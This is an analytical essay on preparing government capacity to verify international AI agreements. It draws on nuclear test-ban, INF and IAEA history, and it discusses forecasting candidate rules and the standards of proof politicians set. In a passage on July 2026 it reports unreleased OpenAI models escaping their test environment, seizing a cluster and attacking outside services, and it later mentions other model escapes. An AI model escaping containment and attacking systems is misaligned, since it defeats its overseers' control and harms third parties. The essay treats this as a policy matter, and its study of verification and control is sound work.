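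By then the United States was already paying for better ways to detect nuclear tests. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the Defense Department started a research programme on 2 September 1959 and funded it through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The programme became known as Vela, and its satellites were the first part to prove useful. The first pair went into orbit in 1963 to look for the kinds of test that the new treaty banned, according to *Vela*, an account by ARPA's successor, DARPA.

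Seismology took longer and cost $202 million before 1970, unadjusted for inflation. The money paid for large arrays of instruments and a standard network of 120 stations around the world. Jon Peterson trained the network's installers in Albuquerque (*Oral history interview with Jon Peterson*, 1997). By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales estimate that, with the network proposed in Geneva, seismologists could have done about ten times better than that.

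A full ban did not follow. States carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the early talks failed, and ARPA's yearly budget for seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979. When negotiations picked up in the late 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories took less than 18 months to build an unattended seismic station designed to operate inside the other side's territory. But in 1989 Sandia reported that negotiators had still not gone beyond a 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, partly because of concerns about verification, even though the standard of 1963 had been met.

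Scientists from rival countries kept working together during these years. Sweden proposed a technical group so that at least some progress could continue (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2019), and governments set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Its members, mostly seismologists, worked on how countries could work together to detect and identify nuclear tests. By August 1991 they had held 32 formal sessions in Geneva, according to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Console's *The GSE Story* traces the basic idea to a 1969 study that described a possible network of 50 to 100 high-quality stations.

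The group also ran large trials. NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) describes how the third was providing lessons for a permanent monitoring system while diplomats were still negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Some of the American money also eventually proved useful, when a seismic research centre that ARPA had funded developed into the prototype for the treaty's data centre.

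The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring system works anyway. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the system has about 300 sensor stations, cost roughly $100 million to run in 2020 and detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

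### Rehearsing with a rival, and alone

The verification problem for the 150-kiloton treaty of 1974 was how to measure the size of an explosion. The United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists went to each other's test sites, in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, and measured how quickly an explosion crushed a cable in the ground. A larger explosion crushes the cable faster, so anyone who knows the local geology can work out the yield.

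The Moscow Times (2018) reports that experts used the results to agree on additional verification measures, and that the United States ratified the treaty on 8 December 1990. The experiment led to ratification within two years, after 14 years of argument had failed to. Politics also helped, since the two countries had signed the INF Treaty only months before the experiment. The US Energy Department also funded the method, spending $14.5 million in 1990 on measuring underground tests at the test site.

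Around 1988 to 1990, while states were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, British officials staged mock inspections of their own government's sensitive sites, without a rival state taking part. The planned treaty would let foreign inspectors demand access to a suspect site at short notice, even if its secrets had nothing to do with chemical weapons, so officials needed to learn what they could show and what they had to cover. The convention, which opened for signature in 1993, allows a host to shroud sensitive equipment if it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. In 1990, the United States spent $14.5 million preparing for the same convention, including on trial inspections and an evaluation of how states might cheat.

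A mock inspection needs no treaty, no partner and hardly any new technology. A government could begin with one of its own data centres.

### Iraq and the sites that nobody declared

In all these cases the main risk was having too little ready. The IAEA had a different problem in 1991. It had been inspecting nuclear sites for decades but had missed Iraq's weapons programme.

Under the agreements that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to apply in the early 1970s, each state declared its nuclear sites and materials, and inspectors checked the accounts. This worked well for declared sites. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from one. States that cheated did so in facilities they had not declared. Iraq ran its secret programme partly in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were visiting, and came close to having a weapon.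 Outsiders discovered the programme only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement without the IAEA noticing.

The negotiators had reasons for leaving this gap. Baker lists four explanations that experts have given, while noting that they usually offer little evidence:

- They expected national intelligence agencies to find secret sites and report them.
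- They thought most states would find it too difficult to build everything needed for a secret programme.
- They believed that no state would accept inspectors with a right to go almost anywhere.
- They had no good method for finding hidden sites.

Baker thinks the first assumption was wrong, at least for Iraq, and that the others were true at the time but not for long. A government planning AI verification today could easily make the same assumptions about hidden data centres.

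After 1991 some reforms took effect faster than others. The IAEA concluded that its existing agreements already gave it powers it had not been using, such as asking for the designs of new facilities earlier and taking environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear material, and it started to use them. It also needed new powers, including access to many more places at 24 hours' notice. The model agreement of 1997 set these out, but each state had to accept it separately. In 2021, thirty years after the discovery in Iraq, 132 states had both the old and the new agreement in force, and the IAEA was still assessing whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear activities.

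### Starting with an incomplete system

Baker concludes that AI verification would face problems no worse than those nuclear arms control managed, provided governments prepare in advance. They would need to develop affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing secrets, and to set up an initial, incomplete verification system with the authority to close its gaps quickly when the political will appears.

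The second piece of advice comes from the nuclear cases, where each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. The first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors. They expanded during the 1960s to all of a state's declared nuclear facilities, and in the 1990s to undeclared ones. American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before they checked the long-range missiles both countries depended on most. Early in the IAEA's history, states would have regarded an unannounced visit as a violation of their sovereignty, but officials who had seen inspections work found it easier to accept more of them.

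For AI, a first system might consist of a register of large chip clusters and a few inspections a year at the biggest data centres. The rules for changing it would matter most. If a committee of the parties could add new instruments or lower the size threshold by majority vote, the system could expand within months of an accident, whereas changes that needed approval from each country's legislature might take as long as the nuclear reforms did. The negotiators of the early nuclear agreements had a reason to avoid making changes so easy, because they feared that states would use this flexibility to weaken the rules.

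Iraq is the best example in support of Baker's advice, but it also shows the risk of following it. The IAEA could act quickly in 1991 because it had inspectors, experience and unused powers. But its incomplete system had been in place for about twenty years, and states seriously tried to repair it only after a near-disaster. An AI verification system that covered only declared data centres could give the same false comfort. A government that follows Baker's advice should at least say publicly which of the four checks its system cannot yet perform.

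Baker's optimism has limits. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but few states have seriously tried to cheat them, so this record is less reassuring than it sounds. Baker also wrote that states would probably accept less expense and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they gave AI security a low priority. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, a company that would be inspected under an AI verification system.

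### How much of this carries over to AI

These cases are a biased sample, because Toivanen studied a treaty that leaders signed, and historians rarely write about instruments that were never used. A fair test would list everything that governments prepared and count how much of it they used. Nobody seems to have made such a list, but some of the work was certainly wasted. One American official who had worked on the missile treaties complained to the Office of Technology Assessment that some laboratory studies were "built in a vacuum" and contained proposals that policymakers already knew were unacceptable.

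Vela suggests that governments can limit the waste by choosing preparations that are useful even without a treaty. Its seismologists waited 37 years for a comprehensive ban, but their work was useful throughout because the United States wanted to know about Soviet tests anyway. Similarly, a government can use a chip register to enforce export controls, and skilled model testers to apply its domestic rules. A neutral data centre for a rival's models, however, would be useful only under a treaty.

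A more serious doubt is that political will may have mattered more than technical preparation, since leaders who want a treaty badly enough can evidently sign one without finished verification tools. Gottemoeller recounts that the INF Treaty's central idea, to eliminate this class of missile entirely, came from a US official who expected the Soviets to refuse it. They did at first, but by 1987 they had changed their minds, and the two governments signed without waiting for the neutron detector or the X-ray machine. In 2002, when President Bush regarded Russia as a friend, the two countries signed an arms treaty with no verification measures of its own.

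The test ban talks of 1958 to 1963 are the main evidence on the other side, because the leaders apparently wanted a full ban and weak monitoring helped to prevent it. Even there, politics and technology are hard to separate. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first rejected the Geneva meeting because he saw a test ban as a political matter, not a scientific one. No case here shows that preparation by itself produced an agreement, but preparation plausibly affected how much the agreements could cover and how soon inspectors could start work.

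AI also leaves much less time. The table shows how long the main preparations took.

| Preparation | Work began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vela satellites | 1959 | In orbit in 1963 |
| Vela seismology | 1959 | Met the 1963 standard by the late 1960s |
| Group of Scientific Experts | 1976 | Treaty in 1996 |
| Portal for missile factories | Late 1983 | Demonstration due in early 1987, treaty that December |
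| Joint Verification Experiment | 1988 | Treaty ratified in December 1990 |
| Wider nuclear safeguards | 1991 | Model agreement in 1997, then ratification state by state |

The Group of Scientific Experts' twenty-year timeline is not a realistic model for AI, but the technical work did not need that long. Much of the time was spent waiting for politicians. The portal and the Joint Verification Experiment took two to four years, which is within the range researchers now estimate for the main AI tools.

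If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 81 in four years. An AI Verifier will have to replace part of its knowledge every year, whereas seismologists could keep adding to theirs between 1959 and 1996 because the physics of an underground explosion did not change.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent method for detecting a harmful outcome in advance, and researchers can't yet interpret a model's inner workings well enough to convince all their colleagues. The nuclear cases are therefore a better guide to counting chips, sealing equipment and inspecting buildings than to judging whether a model is dangerous. Baker's argument is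 about chips, so this objection doesn't undermine most of it.

Two fairly modest measures from nuclear arms control best suit a short timetable. The first is to keep a team of experienced engineers, which a government can do without knowing which treaty will come. Sandia could take on a three-month demonstration because it already had engineers who had worked on related problems. The second is to run a joint trial with a rival, if the rival is willing. This can settle a technical dispute faster than years of argument, as the Joint Verification Experiment did.

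Work on legal powers should start first. The IAEA could use powers it already had but had not been using as soon as it chose to, while new powers took years to negotiate and decades to spread across countries. A government drafting its first AI inspection law could include the right to enter undeclared data centres, even if it has no inspectors.

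## Forecasting which agreements a government will be asked to verify

The right to enter an undeclared data centre would help a Verifier under almost any AI agreement. Most other preparation depends at least partly on what the agreement says. For example, biologists who can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon are no use for measuring the size of a training run. A government that prepares early therefore has to guess which rules it will have to check. It can do this in five steps:

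1. Collect signals of political demand, such as bills, summit statements, opinion polls and requests from industry, and note how much power each source has.
2. Turn the signals into a list of candidate rules, including rules that the government itself opposes.
3. Break each rule into claims that a Verifier could find to be true or false.
4. List the evidence, skills and legal powers that each claim requires.
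5. Fund first whatever most of the candidates share, and spend only a little on the rest until an agreement looks likely.

The list should include unwelcome rules because governments change their minds, as the United States did over mobile missiles in the 1980s.

People who build verification tools want this forecasting done. Amodo, an engineering firm that makes such tools, asks companies and governments in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* to tell it which claims matter most. It explains that some of these tools can check several rules while others can check only one. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, proposed that government, industry and philanthropists form a consortium to speed up development of the technology. Among other things, the consortium would define what its members want to verify and by when.

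### Five families of agreement

Harack and colleagues sort possible international agreements into five families. They take one or two examples from each and estimate how well states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge: one state gives another AI-related knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
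| Transfer resources: one state gives another AI-related resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources: states combine resources for a common goal | Pooling resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies: states get ready to detect AI emergencies and respond | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
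| Regulate: states apply shared rules to AI development and use | Rules on data-centre computing | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" in the first two rows concern misuse. A state that hands over chips or knowledge has to accept the risk that the recipient will use them against it, and better instruments would reduce this risk only slightly. Pooling is easier because a shared institution, by design, tends to show its members where the resources go. One precedent, the European Coal and Steel Community, did this for industries its members considered vital to their security.

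Preparation matters most for the last two families, because both require a state to show which rules its computers have followed, and no state can yet do this convincingly. The estimates also rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it. A treaty that exempted such work would probably be easier to verify, but it would also give a state that wanted to cheat an obvious way to conceal violations.

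The first agreement between the United States and China may well be of a type that is easy to verify. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced government talks on AI as a formal outcome of the summit. The US government had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described the plan. IFP wants the United States to use the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Guidelines and an exchange of knowledge about risks would need experts and diplomats but hardly any instruments. A government that found such an agreement easy to verify could overestimate its readiness for the next one.

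### What people asked for in 2026

Most public demand in 2026 was for rules that nobody can yet verify between states. In a letter published on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing the frontier means slowing it on purpose, and automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, quotes a version with 1,224 signatures, and IFP later counted more than 1,300.

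The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This makes the letter an unusually direct request for verification capacity, but it is much less clear about the rule to be verified. IFP complains that "pacing" is vague and could cover many different policies.

An accident that month had added to the alarm. According to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models escaped the closed environment where the company was running them, took over one of its computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. Experts cited by Fortune say the companies want neutral rules that bind everyone at once and a way to verify that a slowdown is happening.

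In September the heads of the companies joined in. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed the idea, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. As Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe it, the essay sets out four agreements that world leaders could make, starting with the most feasible:

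- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons
- tests before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body
- a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop better versions of themselves
- a substantial limit on the overall pace of AI development, or even a pause.

This is close to a ready-made list of candidate rules, ranked by someone who talks to governments. But it ranks what leaders might sign, which can differ from what they could verify. For example, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons looks easy to agree on, but to check it fully, a Verifier would have to know what people ask of AI models in secret laboratories as well as on public services. Governments might therefore sign such a ban without any verification, as the United States and Russia did with their 2002 arms treaty.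 A forecast should give separate probabilities that an agreement will happen and that leaders will want to verify it.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill on 3 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, so the government would need a way to verify them. A separate bill, which Sanders announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would put a moratorium on AI data centres.

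Less dramatic bills may be more useful to a forecaster because they are more specific. IFP describes two from the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report confidentially on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can materially speed up AI research. Either law would create records that a Verifier could later use.

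The White House, by contrast, has long preferred light regulation, partly to stay ahead of China, according to Huamani and Chan. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. Yet even before September, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), fears about cyberattacks had twice forced the administration to improvise regulation, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A government's official position against regulation is evidently a weak guide to what it will do when a particular model frightens officials.

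### Weighing the signals

None of these people can make a treaty on their own. The employees who signed the letter cannot bind anyone, and a chief executive can slow only one company. Some also have interests at stake. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would be setting the rules for everyone. Huamani and Chan also quote Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who thinks the necessary coordination between countries is currently "highly unrealistic".

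A forecaster should count conditional support for a pause or slowdown as demand for verification, even if no pause ever follows. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, notes that Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused. In February Amodei said something similar about slowing down. Neither was offering to stop first, and both statements depend on knowing what rivals are doing.

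Testing before release looks the most likely candidate to become a binding rule. Amodei asked for it in June, in proposals that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) summarises, and his colleague Jack Clark wrote in July that everyone at the frontier agreed on testing by third parties. Anthropic's policy chief later called for a national law with the power to block unsafe models. The demand to pace automated research is newer, and its many supporters have not agreed on what the rule would be. An American ban on superintelligence is unlikely while the president opposes much milder measures, but it belongs on the list because the United States could hardly propose a ban to China without verification.

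The timing of agreements is even harder to forecast than their content. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to take over AI research fully by 2028, while a simple model from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, projects that AI will do more than 99% of the research tasks by 2032. A three-year build that began in December 2026 would finish in December 2029. That would be at least a year too late for a rule on automated research if the company leaders are right, but would leave about two years to spare if METR's projection is right.

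### Turning a goal into a claim

Governments can't inspect a goal like "safe AI development" unless it is turned into concrete, checkable claims. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) examines how to do this so that China and the United States could cooperate with more confidence.

Suppose the goal is to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can supervise. Amodo offers three claims that a Verifier might check instead:

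- A given set of chips is running finished models and not training new ones.
- The model that a company uses for its own AI research is a specific model that has passed certain tests.
- A training run is following agreed code and data.

Each claim is much narrower than the goal. If a cluster only runs finished models, those models could still write code for an experiment on another cluster. If the model doing the research has passed its tests, it could still produce a successor that would fail them. A government can identify which other claims the agreement needs by asking, for each claim, how a Prover could keep the claim true but defeat its purpose.

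Scher and Thiergart acknowledge making a compromise of this kind. They think an ideal agreement might require international approval of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe. They mostly analysed limits on pre-training compute instead, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say what a safety case should contain. That choice was reasonable for a research report, but a government that copied it without thinking could end up preparing for whichever rule is easiest to measure.

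The Sanders-Casar bill shows how much work this step can involve. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Negotiators would first need to choose the tasks, decide which humans to compare the AI with, and set a numerical limit for "easily", such as a maximum amount of further training. A verifier would then have to test a model as it is and try to improve it. The bill would also have the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, although a developer can hardly prove that it kept no copy.

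Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to checking claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Tools that other groups have proposed fit these labels fairly well. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators an office and an access badge at each AI company is an example of oversight. Spot checks, in which the Verifier reruns a small part of the declared work, come close to proof. Infrastructure would include power meters and secure chips.

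Shih and colleagues describe the three methods as complementary. One of Amodo's claims, that a cluster is running the tested model, shows why. An evaluator on the site could watch engineers load the model, but the engineers might swap it later. If the company had handed over a copy of the model, the Verifier could rerun a sample of the model's answers on trusted equipment and would detect a swap that affected the sample. A secure chip could record every model it loads, but such chips are years from wide use. A government that expects to verify this claim soon should probably begin with on-site evaluators and sample reruns. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

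### Three rules compared

The examples below apply the last two steps of the procedure to three rules: a cap on large training runs, a ban on AI systems doing AI research unsupervised, and compulsory testing before release.

To verify a cap on training compute, the verifier mainly has to check that no declared run exceeded the cap and that nobody has enough undeclared chips to exceed it in secret. The verifier needs engineers who can work out how much compute a run used, even if the developer split it between several sites.

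To verify the ban on unsupervised research, a government might mainly need to check that a qualified person reviewed every experiment above a certain size before it ran. IFP proposes that companies voluntarily publish information that would serve as evidence, including the ratio of computing used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones, how often people review or intervene in each type of task, and how the number of human research staff is changing.

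This rule is probably the hardest of the three to verify. Chips perform the same calculation whoever thought of the experiment, so a power meter cannot show whether a human was in charge. The Verifier would depend on company records and on what staff say. Even accurate records might mislead, since someone who approves 500 experiments a day is not meaningfully supervising them.

To verify an agreement to test models before release, a government would need to confirm that the released model is the one that passed and that the test measures the danger in question. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that regulation will have less force unless companies keep investing in "scientifically valid" ways to test their models.

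| Capacity | Cap on large training runs | Ban on unsupervised AI research | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand declarations and to inspect | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Tools that show what declared chips are running | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Secure premises for examining models and code | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Chip register and search for hidden data centres | Essential | Essential | Useful |
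| Whistleblower protection and staff interviews | Useful | Essential | Useful |
| Specialists who can test what a model can do | No | Useful | Essential |
| Method for adding up the compute in a training run | Essential | No | No |
| Audit of who proposed and approved each experiment | No | Essential | No |
| Secret tests for dangerous abilities, with experts in biology and cyber security | No | No | Essential |

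All three rules need the capacity in the top three rows, so that capacity should come first. Each item in the bottom three rows is needed for only one rule. Some entries are debatable. For example, a Verifier might not have to search for hidden data centres to enforce testing before release, because a public release is visible to everyone. But the search becomes essential if the rule also covers models a company keeps for its own use, and the July accident involved unreleased models.

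A government should immediately start the items in the top rows with the longest lead times, especially the tools that show what chips are running. For the bottom rows, it could pay a few people to design the compute method or the experiment audit on paper, and leave the expensive work until one rule looks more likely than the others.

### When the forecast is wrong

An obvious objection is that nobody can forecast politics well enough for this. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues described ten methods for detecting two kinds of violation, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. By 2026, AI company employees were asking for tools to pace research that AI systems do inside authorised data centres, much of which might involve neither violation. Wasil and colleagues were not trying to predict the demands of 2026, but a government that had used their list as its forecast would have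 missed this important one.

Shared capacity is a partial answer because it does not depend on picking the right rule. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the chances that a government will have to verify each of the three rules by the time its equipment is ready. The chance *P* that it will need equipment common to all three lies between two limits:

largest of (*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃) ≤ *P* ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃

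Suppose the chance of adoption is 10% for the training cap, 15% for the research ban and 25% for the testing rule. Equipment that can help verify all three then has a 25% to 50% chance of being useful, compared with 10% for equipment that only the training cap needs. The chance is 25% if the training cap and research ban are adopted only alongside the testing rule, and 50% if no two rules are adopted together. If each piece of equipment costs $30 million, the government pays $60 million to $120 million per expected use of the shared equipment and $300 million per expected use of the specialised kind.

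If the forecaster had the cap and the tests the wrong way round, the cap's true chance is 25%. The figures for shared equipment do not change, but the specialised equipment becomes two and a half times as good a purchase as it seemed. Building for several agreements therefore protects a government against preparing for the wrong one. However, shared equipment is also a bad buy if all three rules are much less likely than the forecaster thought, because there may never be an agreement to verify.

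IFP responds to that problem by preferring measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks never arrive. This approach fits the experience of Vela. Laws that protect whistleblowers easily qualify. So does more funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing frontier AI, because several departments could use its expertise. IFP would give it at least $84 million a year. Hardware for verification experiments costs less but has fewer other uses. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. These sums are small compared with the US budget for verification research in 1990.

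An agency with the power to inspect every large data centre could abuse that power or help big companies keep out small ones. IFP therefore also advises governments to avoid creating any regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, or putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. By this standard, a register of only chip owners and locations is fairly safe, but a permanent right to read any company's training code is much less so. A government could draft that power in advance without bringing it into force.

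A more serious weakness of funding the shared items first is that they do not complete any of the three regimes in the table. A government that stopped at the sixth row could monitor thousands of chips and still be unable to tell whether a person had approved the experiments running on them. It needs to know how long the missing pieces would take to build. Waiting is sensible if the experiment audit takes three months to build from a finished design, but if it takes two years, the government has to start before it knows whether anyone will want the audit, and accept that the money may be wasted.

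Crises are even harder to forecast, because they can produce demands that nobody anticipated. After the July accident, the pressing question was whether companies could contain models they had not yet released. Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited escapes by OpenAI and Anthropic models in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) and called for mandatory rules. Verifying a treaty on containment would take evidence that none of the three rules in the table requires, such as proof that a training cluster has no working connection to the internet. Most of the items in the top rows would still help, since inspectors would need to enter the building and examine the network.

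IFP expects frightened politicians to turn to crude measures, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres. The one real advantage of such measures is that other countries can check them by satellite. Leaders who want an agreement quickly may choose a crude rule only because they can't verify any other kind. IFP warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. A government that dislikes AI regulation therefore has its own reason to pay for these tools, which would let it offer something narrower than a ban.

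Governments can also practise for demands they have not foreseen. IFP proposes a competition in which teams with real computing clusters work through a series of mock agreements, based on what companies and governments say they might want. A cheaper version needs only a conference room. Twice a year, an official outside the verification team could write a new rule and give the team a week to produce the claims, the evidence and a list of what it could not check. Any gap that turned up under several unrelated rules would get higher priority for funding.

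## Forecasting how much proof politicians will demand

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government made its own political judgement about how much of that doubt it could accept. They also disagreed about other things, including how inspections would work, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

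Science could not have settled the dispute. Suppose seismologists had been unable to explain 100 tremors a year, and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have had a 3% chance of visiting the right one under the Soviet offer and a 7% chance under the American one. A leader who thought that even a small risk of exposure would deter cheating could have accepted either offer, but one who wanted to be nearly certain would not have been satisfied with either.

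A government's adequacy standard is how much doubt about compliance it will accept. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for the US Congress, no treaty is "100% verifiable". A government preparing to verify an AI agreement therefore has to forecast this standard as well as what the agreement will require. Verifying the same cap on training runs might take a few inspectors under a lenient standard and years of hardware development under a strict one.

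### Sincere doubts and convenient ones

A politician who demands more proof may want to be sure the other side will comply, or may want the talks to fail. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found both motives in the long argument over test bans. Governments agreed on verification when the key players, at home and abroad, wanted a deal and thought that workable verification would not cost too much. They failed partly because the superpowers treated verification as a contest, which encouraged both to look for chances to cheat or spy, and partly because opponents of arms control made the real difficulties worse in order to block agreement. Gallagher's account ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a full test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify one.

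Real doubts about verification can become useful to opponents of an agreement, as happened in the debate over a nuclear test ban. Scientists first described in 1959 how a country could muffle the shock of a bomb by exploding it in a large underground cavity. Corden recounts that this became a concern, and that in 1962 the United States insisted on seismic stations inside the Soviet Union as well as inspections. Daley stresses that the problem was genuine. How much it mattered depended on assumptions about the geology, the difficulty of building the cavity and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a ban could assume that everything would go right for the cheat, and supporters could assume the reverse. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article in *Science & Global Security*, concludes that opponents delayed a ban by presenting uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal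 flaw in seismology.

Presidents have used the tactic too. Gerard Smith led the American side in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). He recalled that President Nixon told the delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and that Nixon must have known the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. The story appears in *The politics of verification*, a 1980s study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

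The motives of politicians who ask for little proof are also hard to infer. Gallagher (2002), in *Verification and advanced co-operative security*, suggests that they may care more about reaching an agreement than about compliance, want to protect their own secrets, or have no real interest in limits on their own forces.

Politicians' public demands are weak evidence of what would satisfy them. Before talks begin, officials could privately ask influential politicians what evidence would be enough. An answer such as "a 90% chance of catching a secret training run" gives engineers a target. A politician who can't name any sufficient evidence probably objects to the agreement itself, so better instruments won't win their vote.

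How much proof a treaty needs depends mostly on the senators whose votes decide whether it passes. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) explains that a US president who submits a treaty to the Senate must include a formal assessment of verification, and that the intelligence agencies will probably supply their own. Approval takes two thirds of the senators voting. The Senate approved New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26, only six more than it needed. The proof therefore had to satisfy the 65th most willing senator, and a treaty on AI would have to meet the same two-thirds threshold.

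### From "adequate" to "effective" verification

In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Officials in the Reagan administration thought this too lenient. They believed the Soviet Union might break treaty terms even where it gained no military advantage, and that letting it do so would harm the United States politically. They wanted to detect those violations as well, and called the new standard "effective verification". *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, describes effective verification as a more stringent test that emphasised on-site inspection.

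The language changed more than the practice did. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* reports that Paul Nitze, the American negotiator, defined effective verification as detecting any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. This is almost the old definition, though Secretary of State James Baker later added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations. When Nitze defended the INF Treaty in 1988, he claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence", and the Congressional Research Service judges that the two standards looked much alike in such testimony. Forecasters should pay more attention to what officials have accepted than to the adjective they use.

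Beneath the terminology, SIPRI describes three schools of thought. They would react very differently if, say, a company trained a model with 3% more compute than a treaty allowed:

- The "substantive" school would ask whether the extra 3% made any military difference. Harold Brown, President Carter's Defense Secretary, argued that cheating small enough to escape notice would not be worth the risk, and that cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time.
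- The "legalistic" school would treat the 3% as a breach, because a country that gets away with small violations may try larger ones. Monitors would need far more sensitive equipment, which would also raise more false alarms.
- The "metaphysical" school would distrust even a clean record, since a successful cheat leaves no evidence. No verification system can satisfy this demand.

A senator told Brown that Mrs Brown would be suspicious of a husband who called himself "adequately" faithful. Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. In arms control, the alternative to imperfect verification is usually no agreement.

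SIPRI prefers the substantive approach but admits it is hard to defend in public. One proposal would have accepted a ban on making nuclear explosive material if monitors could detect secret production of more than 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. That seemed reasonable militarily. But 1% of the stockpile a year was enough for at least 1,000 weapons, and Brown warned that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*. AI negotiators could face the same problem. If a country had 5 million chips and monitors could lose track of 1% of them, the missing 50,000 would be about the lowest public estimate of the number Google used to train Gemini Ultra.

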